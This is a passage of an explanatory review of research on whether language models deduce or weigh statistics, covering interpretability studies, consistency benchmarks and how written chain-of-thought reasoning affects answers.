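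The evidence that these heads matter is good for Qwen3. Removing 64 of them from the 14-billion-weight model lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing 64 heads outside the three groups slightly increased its preference for the right answer. But in Mistral, removing unrelated heads also seriously hurt performance. Llama's accuracy started at only 60.2%, so it had little room to fall, and the three groups of heads were hard to tell apart.

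Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts that the model got right both before and after a change that reversed the answer. When the facts came first, this was about 75% of pairs for Qwen3 but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Guessing at random between two answers would get 25% of pairs right, so many of Llama's and Mistral's successes may have been luck. The study also shows when the MLPs are important but not what they compute, so it does not identify where or how the model works out that "¬A or ¬B" is true, which is the most important step for deduction.

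### Approximate symbols

Symbolic reasoning also requires a network to represent which symbol is where. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a study led from Yale University, test whether networks solve this by combining each item with its position before adding. In their formula, the representation is

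W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a list of numbers for an item, each r is a list of numbers for a role such as "subject", and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b only stretch, rotate or shift the result.

For example, if A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3). Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from CA and adding 2 × (1, 0) gives (2, 1), which is BA.

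McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the open model GPT-OSS-20b while it did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of computer code and rewrote sentences. They then replaced the model's own representations of each problem with the ones the formula gave. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the original on every task. They also edited individual parts of the representations. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside the network should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time.

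The researchers also tested whether the network combined items and roles systematically or had a separate code for each combination. They fitted the formula with some combinations left out, then tested it on those. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the formula did clearly better than it could have if each combination had its own code.

These results show that the model represents premises in a form that rules could operate on, but not how it gets from premises to a conclusion. McCoy and colleagues leave that question for later work. The researchers also chose the roles they tested.

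McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. Their best evidence comes from another experiment, in which they trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a model's representation of the full stop at its end. The decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's own representations, but 96% from the formula's versions of them. It had never trained on the formula's versions, so it had apparently learned a regular structure that the model's own representations follow with some noise.

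### Symbols and combinations missing from training

A rule of logic applies to any symbol, including a new one. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to solve logic problems by writing out each application of modus ponens. The models did well with symbols from the training data, but standard models failed when even one symbol was new.

One reason is that the models had learned never to write the new symbols. Another comes from how a network chooses its next token. It has a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, the token's output vector, and gives high scores to tokens whose vectors match its current state. Training never has a reason to raise the score of a token that does not occur in the corpus, so it pushes the vectors of all such tokens in similar directions. Weight decay also shrinks these vectors slightly at each step.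 Lazić and colleagues prove that, for a simple training method, the distance between the vectors of two unseen tokens changes at each step by a factor of at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight decay strength, r is the limit on the size of the network's state, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on the training data. As the model learns that these tokens don't occur, p approaches zero and the vectors move closer together. If ηλ is 0.0001, for instance, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 50,000 steps. The model then has trouble distinguishing new symbols.

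When Lazić and colleagues kept the vectors fixed at their random starting values, the models could reason with new symbols, most reliably when they had an extra attention mechanism for copying tokens from the prompt. The original failure therefore seems to come mainly from how the network reads and writes symbols, and is weaker evidence about whether it learned modus ponens. The failure is also milder in large models. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the average similarity between the vectors of deliberately unused tokens, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, was 0.78 in the model with 1 billion weights and 0.24 in the one with 27 billion. An unfamiliar name in ordinary text is usually made up of familiar tokens anyway.

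Failures on new combinations of familiar symbols are harder to reconcile with deduction. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to find truth values that make a formula true, and left certain combinations of operators out of the training data. The networks handled most of the missing combinations. But when "not" was never applied to "or" in training, for example, standard transformers failed on even the simplest formulas that required it. They seem to have learned negation separately for each operator. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network with symbolic structure could also fail this way, because it may develop that structure only for the combinations in its training data.

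### Answers made of separate contributions

Other interventions have found computations that look much less like rules. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), studied how models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of many things connected with it, whether or not they are countries. Others attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whether or not they have anything to do with the Colosseum. Neither group would settle the answer alone, but Italy gets support from both. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

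| Candidate | From "Colosseum" | From "country" | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so a lead of 2 makes Italy about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as Rome. Adding scores multiplies odds, which is also how Bayes' theorem combines independent pieces of evidence. This is probably the clearest case of statistical weighting inside a model. But if "Colosseum" gave Rome a score of 6, the model would wrongly answer "Rome", which is not a country. The models that advised walking to a car wash may have made a similar mistake by giving the short distance more weight than the need to bring the car.

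Language models may not do arithmetic by the exact method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced the arithmetic of several open models to a small set of neurons, the individual units of the MLPs. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit it. Many neurons together usually made the right answer the most probable, though none could solve a problem alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

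In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe some of the same models differently. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a spiral, and interventions supported this finding. They also proposed that the models add by combining rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. Both descriptions could be true, because neurons that each cover a narrow range might together carry out a rotation. Identifying what single neurons do therefore does not rule out a more general procedure.

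In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found separate pathways working in parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with more readable components, traced how these affected one another, and checked the results by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying the 1.

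The same work gives evidence of latent reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model both combined two facts and used a direct association. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may be unusually clear.

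### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents led to an answer. Retraining a model without each document in turn would settle this, but it would cost far too much. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated the effect with influence functions. In simplified form, the influence of a document on an answer is

(gradient on the answer) · H⁻¹ (gradient on the document)

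This resembles the gradient product that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to explain why a reliable tag helps learning. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for how some weights can change more than others with little increase in loss.

The study also found that individual documents had less influence, on average, on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, and that total influence varied less between mathematical questions. Both differences were larger in the bigger model. One would expect these results if the models had learned a method from many examples rather than relying on a few close matches.

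Influence functions predict how a model's output would change if its training data were different, without actually retraining the model. In large networks, this prediction is approximate. Influence functions also don't show how the trained network computes its output. For example, a document that demonstrates how to find a slope could have taught the model a general procedure or a collection of narrow heuristics.

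### Directions that track truth

A model that represented whether each statement is true might use this to reject claims that conflict with the rest of what it has learned. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), looked for such a representation in Llama models, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They found a direction in the residual stream that separated true statements from false ones. A direction found with one kind of statement often separated true from false statements of other kinds. Adding it to the representation of a false statement could make the model treat the statement as true, so the model was using this direction.

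The direction tracks more than how predictable a sentence is. The false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France" ends with a more likely word than the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Japan", because "France" often follows "Paris". A probe trained to recognise probable text did badly on such sentences.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, however, that with simple and uncontroversial statements they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". That distinction is the most important one for a corpus that contradicts itself. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, the truth signal marked whichever answer appeared most often with a subject. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on false documents and then probed them. Plausible false claims came to look much like the models' genuine knowledge, though claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained distinguishable.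 Training data can therefore change the signal even when the facts stay the same.

A truth direction also does not show that a model's beliefs are logically consistent. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier truth probes on negated sentences and found that probes trained on ordinary statements did not work reliably on their negations. The network might still represent negated statements correctly in some other way, but a probe that gives a statement and its negation the same label is not measuring truth. Connecting the direction with deduction would require changing the model's judgment of one premise and checking whether its judgments of the consequences change too.

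### Can a weighted sum follow a rule?

A transformer computes by multiplying and adding numbers, and these operations can carry out a logical rule exactly as well as weigh evidence. For example, a unit that receives 1 for each of two true premises, and switches on only if the total is above 1.5, computes "and" without error. Similarly, a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic even though its parts respond to continuous voltages.

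Deduction and statistical weighting differ in whether strong support for one premise can make up for the absence of another. Modus ponens needs both "P" and "if P then Q", so confidence in P cannot replace a missing rule. In the Colosseum example, a strong enough signal from one source can outweigh the lack of support from the other. Researchers can test for this difference by strengthening one signal inside the network, removing the other, and checking whether the conclusion still appears.

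By this standard, Brinkmann and colleagues' deduction heads follow a rule on trees like those in training, because each head's contribution depends only on which point is at the right place in the tree. The scoring method that the same network uses for distant goals does not follow a rule. Claude's addition falls between the two. Its two pathways reliably give the correct answer only as long as the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so that only one number in range has the right last digit. The question remains open for logic in large models, because Chen and colleagues found the heads that gather the premises but did not identify the step that draws the conclusion.

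Even a network that approximates a rule well can fail when it has to apply the rule many times. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 82% of the time. A calculator avoids this because its circuits restore every voltage to one of two standard levels before the next step. Transformers are not guaranteed to make a similar correction between layers. Writing a token has a similar effect, because the next pass reads one definite token even if the network also gave other tokens a substantial probability.

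## Inconsistent answers from deployed models

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of the most widely used models, so much of the evidence about these models comes from comparing their answers. Why a model gives incompatible answers to related questions determines whether it is fair to conclude, as critics often do, that the model does not reason.

### Facts with two documented answers

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remember both sides of a factual disagreement. The researchers used language models to find pairs of conflicting pages among web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from a corpus. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The researchers kept a question only if reliable sources elsewhere supported each answer, and human reviewers checked the results.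 This left 1,094 questions, which make up ElephantBench.

The 32 models had no documents or search tools. They were instructed to give every value they remembered from reputable sources and to note any disagreement.

| Model | Gave both answers | Gave one | Gave neither, or a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
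| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models nearly always gave at least one of the two answers, and they gave both about half the time. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both. One of these questions was when Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints, which some sources date to 1975 and others to 1978.

Models gave both answers more often when something explained the disagreement. Eighteen gave both reported birth dates for Mother Teresa, typically adding that the second was the date of her baptism. Thirty gave both common estimates of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic, 50 million and 100 million. On average, models gave both answers to 38.9% of questions where the sources had measured or estimated something differently, but to 18.0% where reports simply conflicted. This may be because texts about a well-known uncertainty often mention both figures,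 so a model can learn them from the same page.

Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each answer in a public web corpus, excluding the pages they had used to write the questions. When the count for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), models gave both answers 15.1 percentage points more often. The same increase for the more common answer was associated with 10.2 points fewer failures, but models also gave both answers 4.0 points less often. This suggests that exposure to the more common answer affects whether a model learns the fact at all, while exposure to the less common one affects whether it learns that sources disagree. These are correlations, and the public corpus is only a proxy for training data that most developers keep secret.

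The results fit the statistical account but are not evidence against the deductive one, since logic alone can't give someone a date they have never read. Giving only one answer is not always a fault. An early report said that 78 members of New Zealand's parliament had voted for a marriage bill, and the figure was later corrected to 80. A model that answers "80" gets the same score whether it never learned the first number or learned it and rejected it.

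Reasoning before answering usually helped the larger models, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points. It made some small models do worse. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model gave 5 August 1962 as the date of Marilyn Monroe's death and included a note that some accounts give 4 August. With reasoning, its answer was that no reputable source gives a different date.

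Changing the temperature moved the rate of complete answers by less than half a point in the four models tested. Describing the subject with clues instead of naming it made no significant difference in eight leading models. The incomplete answers therefore seem to come mostly from limits on what the models can recall, rather than from chance or wording.

### The same logic in other words

Wording matters much more in tests of logic, which supply the premises or rely on facts that every model has learned. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with five versions of the same question. In one family, the first version gives the premises that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining. The model must then say whether the ground is wet. A second version replaces the rule with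 its contrapositive, that it is not raining if the ground is not wet. In a third, the model must say whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of families. Putting a question into the passive voice had almost no effect, while the contrapositive caused the most trouble. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families, both with and without its built-in reasoning, but the two settings failed on different kinds of question:

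| Kind of question | Consistent families, no reasoning | Consistent families, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("not the case that it is not true that …") | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies (such as inferring rain from wet ground) | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or", "not") | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |

Accuracy on the quantifier questions collapsed because the model answered "Cannot be determined" too often. With high reasoning effort, it gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions, and Gu and Chen scored all 119 as wrong. Without reasoning, it gave that answer five times.

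The gap between accuracy and consistency overstates the problem, because one wrong answer makes a whole family count as inconsistent. A model that answered 98% of questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would be consistent on only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of five-question families. Equivalent premises can also require different inferences. The original rain question needs modus ponens, but the contrapositive version needs modus tollens, which infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". A model that is better at modus ponens than at modus tollens may still be applying rules, but some less reliably than others.

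In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in multi-step problems in logically equivalent forms, for example by changing "if P then Q" to "not P, or Q". They also ran the original problems more than once to measure how much of the inconsistency was chance. Three models, including OpenAI's o3, changed their answers on 21% to 38% of the rewritten problems, about 20 percentage points more than between runs of the originals. Listing the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. It raised one model's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered another's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

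Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence, and that the rewritten problems are not simply harder. As evidence, they compare two rewritten versions of the same problems. o3 solved 12.5% of the problems only in the first version and 10.8% only in the second. These similar rates make it unlikely that one version is much harder overall, but some problems could be harder in the first version and others in the second. A model can also get both versions right without recognising that they are equivalent, by solving each separately.

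Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the problem's size as well as its wording. Their prompts describe a line of people through shuffled statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version changes some statements to the form "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly in 56.8% of pairs, both incorrectly in 10.5%, and only one correctly in 32.7%.

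Vocabulary also affected the models' answers. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of", GPT-4.1's accuracy across all sizes fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was right only half the time. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights improved after the same change. It also scored 87.1% with invented comparative words, used like "taller" and "shorter". With invented words for directions, however, every model tested showed barely better agreement between paired answers than its general preference for "yes" or "no" would produce, even though the prompt stated how the new words were related. A rule that ignores subject matter should work equally well for comparisons and directions.

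Reasoning nearly removed the problem in GPT-5.4 for lines of up to 1,024 people. The two answers agreed 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. With 2,048 people and high effort, the model was right on 94.0% of the original prompts but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. The longest prompts also differed in other ways, so length may not be the only cause. These failures don't necessarily show trouble with long chains of inference, because the question is always about the two ends of the line, and a model can answer it by finding one statement that mentions either person.

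### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Some apparent contradictions come from English itself. Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). For example, if Savir must be at the party, it follows that Savir will probably be there. The researchers negated questions either with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that …?") or with a separate word ("Is it not correct that …?"). Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

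The scoring treats the two forms as having the same answer, but in conversation they often don't. Someone who thinks that Savir will probably come would naturally say "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?", because the question sounds like a request for agreement. Sonnet answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with the prefix and 84.5% of those with "not". A score far below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that the model was answering them as requests for agreement, not guessing. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity.

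The questions without negation give better evidence of faulty inference. The smallest Qwen3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones, so it was mostly saying "yes". Only 10 of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds. They included Claude Opus 4.7, which was right on 89.2% of the valid inferences and 87.0% of the invalid ones. Many of the others were small, and the researchers switched off written reasoning wherever they could. Changing the nationality of the names had little effect on most models, much less than changing the form of the question.

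Open questions avoid the ambiguity of "yes". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares models' answers to ordinary questions before and after adding "not", "never" or a similar expression. For instance, a model that has named a country's capital should name a different city when asked for one that is not the capital. Both open and commercial models often repeated their original answer, and they did so more often when they had been more confident in it. When they did change it, the new answer was usually of the right type. A strong association seems to outweigh the "not", much as stories outweighed warnings in the Negation Neglect experiments.

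### Why larger models can look less consistent

Logical rules also constrain a model's probabilities. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested this on base models with up to 14 billion weights, so their results bear only indirectly on deployed chatbots. If a model accepts "dog" as a way to complete "A golden retriever is a", it should also accept "mammal". The researchers converted the probability of each word into a probability that the model accepts it, allowing for how many other words would fit. If the model accepts "dog" with probability p and "mammal" with probability q, and the two are independent, the rule holds with probability

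1 − p(1 − q)

The rule fails in only one of the four combinations of accepting and rejecting, so a model that treated all four as equally likely would score 0.75. A model must score above 0.75 to pass.

Among the Gemma 3 models, the smallest passed 79.7% of these tests and the largest 45.2%. On a related test with two premises, the rates were 81.0% and 40.4%. These results do not necessarily mean that larger models are worse at logic, because a model can pass easily while giving true statements low probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, a small model that gives "dog" and "mammal" a probability of 0.3 each scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 and passes. A larger model that gives "dog" 0.95 and "mammal" 0.6 scores 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.62 and fails, although it gives both correct words a higher probability.

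Richardson and colleagues found a shift of this kind. The smallest Gemma model tended to give the broader conclusion a higher probability than the specific premise, and the largest did the reverse. They warn against concluding from this that larger models reason worse. People probably write that a golden retriever is a dog more often than that it is a mammal, and a model that predicts text better will reflect this in its probabilities.

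Larger models did not handle negation better either. A model should accept "dog" after exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a", but every model passed fewer than a quarter of these tests. As with Marks and Tegmark's sentences about Paris, next-word probability may be a poor guide to belief here.

### Believable conclusions and familiar riddles

People's logic also depends on what a problem is about. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with older models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. One test used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. From "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays", many people wrongly infer that some students write essays. Far fewer do so when the conclusion is that some students are professors. In earlier research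 described in the paper, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. The models were also biased towards accepting believable conclusions.

Another test was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians and mathematics undergraduates got fewer than half of the abstract versions right.

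The models in that comparison are now obsolete, but newer models show the same bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias often remains when models are prompted to work through syllogisms step by step, with the steps leading to whichever verdict fits common belief. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a possible explanation from work on network internals, which found a circuit for syllogisms and other attention heads that encode beliefs about the subject and interfere with the circuit. If this explanation is right, a model could have a fairly general procedure and still get the wrong answer because the other heads also contribute to the answer's score.

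Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the source of errors that models share with people in everyday problems. They changed either a relation that affects the answer ("north" to "south") or an object that does not (a painting to a mountain). They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the changed prompt into the original. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the relation changed, and others mainly when the object did. Removing the object heads from a Gemma model reduced the similarity between its pattern of errors and people's much more than removing random heads did. Removing the relation heads had less effect than removing random ones. Removing the object heads also lowered accuracy more, so these heads contribute to correct answers too, and some of the lost similarity may come from general damage to the model.

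A second group of 70 people saw some questions twice, and those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong the second time, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention. Small changes of content had very large effects. When people were told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% said that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was changed to stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. Some of them may have assumed that a story that mentions both stew and a stove implies that the stew is being heated, which is a sensible way to read a story but not a valid deduction.

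Models and people can also fail in opposite directions. *The Riddle Riddle* pairs 30 well-known riddles with altered versions that contain no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. Nine models answered without extended reasoning:

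| | Real riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. If a model could reproduce the rest almost word for word, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory of the original caused some of the errors.

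One objection is that expecting a trick is rational, because nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. The researchers reply that the models still fail to check whether the problem needs a trick. This seems right, because the word "Monday" in the prompt removes the puzzle, so even a purely statistical predictor ought to use it. The failure is not universal, since Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally without extended reasoning.

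### What inconsistency proves

In a survey called *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish tasks that a model plainly cannot do from tasks it seems to do well until a small change upsets it. Inconsistent answers usually belong to the second kind, but they can have quite different causes:

| Cause | How to test for it | What it says about reasoning |
|---|---|---|
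| Random sampling | Ask exactly the same question several times | Very little |
| Dependence on context | Keep the question and change the surrounding text or the apparent source | The model may be starting from different premises |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the missing fact | The failure was in recall |
| A misapplied rule | State every premise and change only the logical form | The inference itself is unreliable |

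Sampling explains little of what Liu and colleagues observed. Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the models they tested, changed its answer on 2.6% of problems when only chance differed, and on 18% to 19% when they compared two rewritten versions. Missing knowledge explains much of the inconsistency on ElephantBench. The riddle errors are harder to classify because the prompt contained everything the models needed, but they recalled something that no longer applied. These causes overlap in practice, and researchers cannot separate them from a list of contradictory answers without further tests.

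Even so, inconsistency refutes one strong claim, that all of a model's answers come from a single set of beliefs closed under classical logic. Models sometimes accept a conclusion in one wording and reject it in another, so the set could not be consistent. But in classical logic an inconsistent set entails every statement (the principle of explosion), and models do not agree with everything. This argument assumes that the model understood both questions as intended and that its answers express what it believes, which is doubtful for questions worded like "Is it not correct that …?".

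Inconsistent answers do not show that a model cannot deduce. Frege was an outstanding logician even though his axioms turned out to be inconsistent. A model may also make valid inferences from conflicting premises in two conversations. GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent answers about lines of people when it had to reply at once, but almost perfectly consistent ones with high reasoning effort. The weights were the same, so its earlier failures showed only that it needed more steps to use the ability reliably.

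People make such errors too, including the mathematicians who failed the Wason task, so the errors do not prove that models do not reason. But the comparison does not establish that models do reason. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models solve everyday problems largely by matching patterns. They add that people can step back and notice a mistake, so one slip is weak evidence of what someone could work out with more thought. Models might also resemble people here partly because they learn from text written by people who make these mistakes.

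Consistency is weak evidence of truth. In Jiang and Zhai's test with 2,048 people in line, GPT-5.4's paired answers agreed 82.5% of the time at low reasoning effort, but it was right on only 64.5% of the original prompts and 53.0% of the reworded ones. Guessing would give 50%. At high effort, its accuracy rose on both versions while agreement fell to 67.0%. A model that had fully learned one of Krestnikov's coherent false rules could apply it in every wording and be wrong each time. Methods that make a model's answers agree therefore also need a way to identify the right answer.

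## Written reasoning and machine-checked proofs

If a model writes out its working, a reader can check each line. This is useful because agreement between a model's answers does not show that they are right. Most leading models now write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer.

Suppose a model has to solve −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. To answer immediately, the network has to undo four operations in a single pass. If it writes out the steps, it can undo one at a time:

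1. −4(2x + 13) = −132 (subtract 10 from both sides)
2. 2x + 13 = 33 (divide by −4)
3. 2x = 20 (subtract 13)
4. x = 10 (divide by 2)

Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one, so it never has to find an intermediate result inside the network and then use it, a step where models often fail on two-hop questions. But a mistake in line 2 becomes the premise of line 3.

### Training on answers that a program can check

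Pretraining teaches a model to write steps like those in its corpus, whether or not they are correct. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, by contrast, the model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the right one, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, credit the open model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this training can greatly improve reasoning.

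In the earlier corpus, 70 documents give date A and 30 give date B, so the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If B is right, and further training gives one point for B and nothing for A, a model that gives A probability q scores 1 − q on average, which is highest when q is zero. This optimum does not depend on how many documents support each date. The corpus still affects where the further training starts, and a model that never outputs B never receives the reward for it. Someone also has to supply the correct date, whereas a program can calculate the answer to a sum.

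This kind of reward usually depends only on the final answer, so two mistakes that cancel out earn as much as a correct derivation.

It is also unclear how much this training teaches new reasoning and how much it makes a model use abilities it already had. One way to compare models is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, pass@50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that rarely finds the answer can therefore match a much more reliable one given enough attempts.

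Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens. They did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of problems. The reasoning models did better on a 2024 American school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. The lead may have grown because reasoning training helps most on hard problems, or because the older problems had leaked into the models' training data. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, which favours the second explanation.

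### How a few examples can teach many derivations

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026) offers a theory of how imitating text could teach a model to reason in steps. It places step-by-step reasoning at one end of a spectrum and pattern recognition at the other. In step-by-step reasoning, the next token depends on only a little recent text, such as the latest equation in the solution above. If the next token depends on details scattered over a long text, the model has to recognise the whole pattern, and it has probably never seen one quite like it.

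The theory represents reasoning as a graph. Each point is a short stretch of recent text, each arrow is a possible next step, and a complete derivation is a path along the arrows. Consider a graph with four stages, A to D, and two points at each stage. Every point leads to both points at the next stage, which makes 12 arrows and 16 paths. Four paths are enough to cover all the arrows:

- A1 → B1 → C1 → D1
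- A1 → B2 → C1 → D2
- A2 → B1 → C2 → D1
- A2 → B2 → C2 → D2

A model that learns every step in these examples can also write the other 12 paths. For instance, A1 → B1 → C2 → D2 combines steps from the first, third and fourth examples.

The advantage grows quickly with length. With 20 stages there are 76 arrows and 1,048,576 paths, but four well-chosen paths still cover every arrow. On average, 21 paths picked at random contain all the arrows needed for at least 95% of all paths.

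The researchers prove that, for any graph without loops, the expected number of random examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most the number of arrows divided by ε. While more than a fraction ε of the paths remain uncovered, each new example has a greater than ε chance of being one of them. Each example that is an uncovered path adds at least one new arrow, so this can happen at most as many times as there are arrows.

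In experiments, small transformers learned more than 95% of the paths in some graphs after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. The researchers then hid the structure by changing what the symbols stood for from one part of a path to the next. A model that had found the underlying pattern would have needed no more examples than before, but the transformers needed more, in line with the larger number of arrows in the disguised graph. They had learned to recombine particular steps, but not a rule that applies to any symbols. The theory therefore explains how a model could write new derivations from familiar steps, but not how it could find a new kind of step.

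### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model could write a sensible derivation and still reach its answer in some other way. To test this, the same researchers fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on equations like the one above:

| What the model learned to write | Answers that were correct | Correct answers with a wrong derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation and the resulting equation | 97.3% | None |
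| Operations only ("subtract 10 from both sides") | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| The answer alone | 56.4% | – |

Writing the operations without the equations barely helped. The researchers then replaced an equation partway through a derivation with one from a different problem. The model that wrote every equation tended to solve the substituted equation, which is good evidence that its answer came from the written text.

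This dependence also made the model fragile. In another test, the researchers replaced 30% of each model's operations with random ones, which the model then had to undo. The model that wrote every equation gave 190 correct answers, and the one that wrote only operations gave 428. The second model was less affected by the random operations because it largely ignored its own working.

The benefit of written reasoning depends at least partly on what the model writes, not just on how much. On questions about what the characters in a story believed, a model that wrote out the full current situation after each event scored 86.6%, while one that wrote a commentary of roughly the same length without it scored 43.8%.

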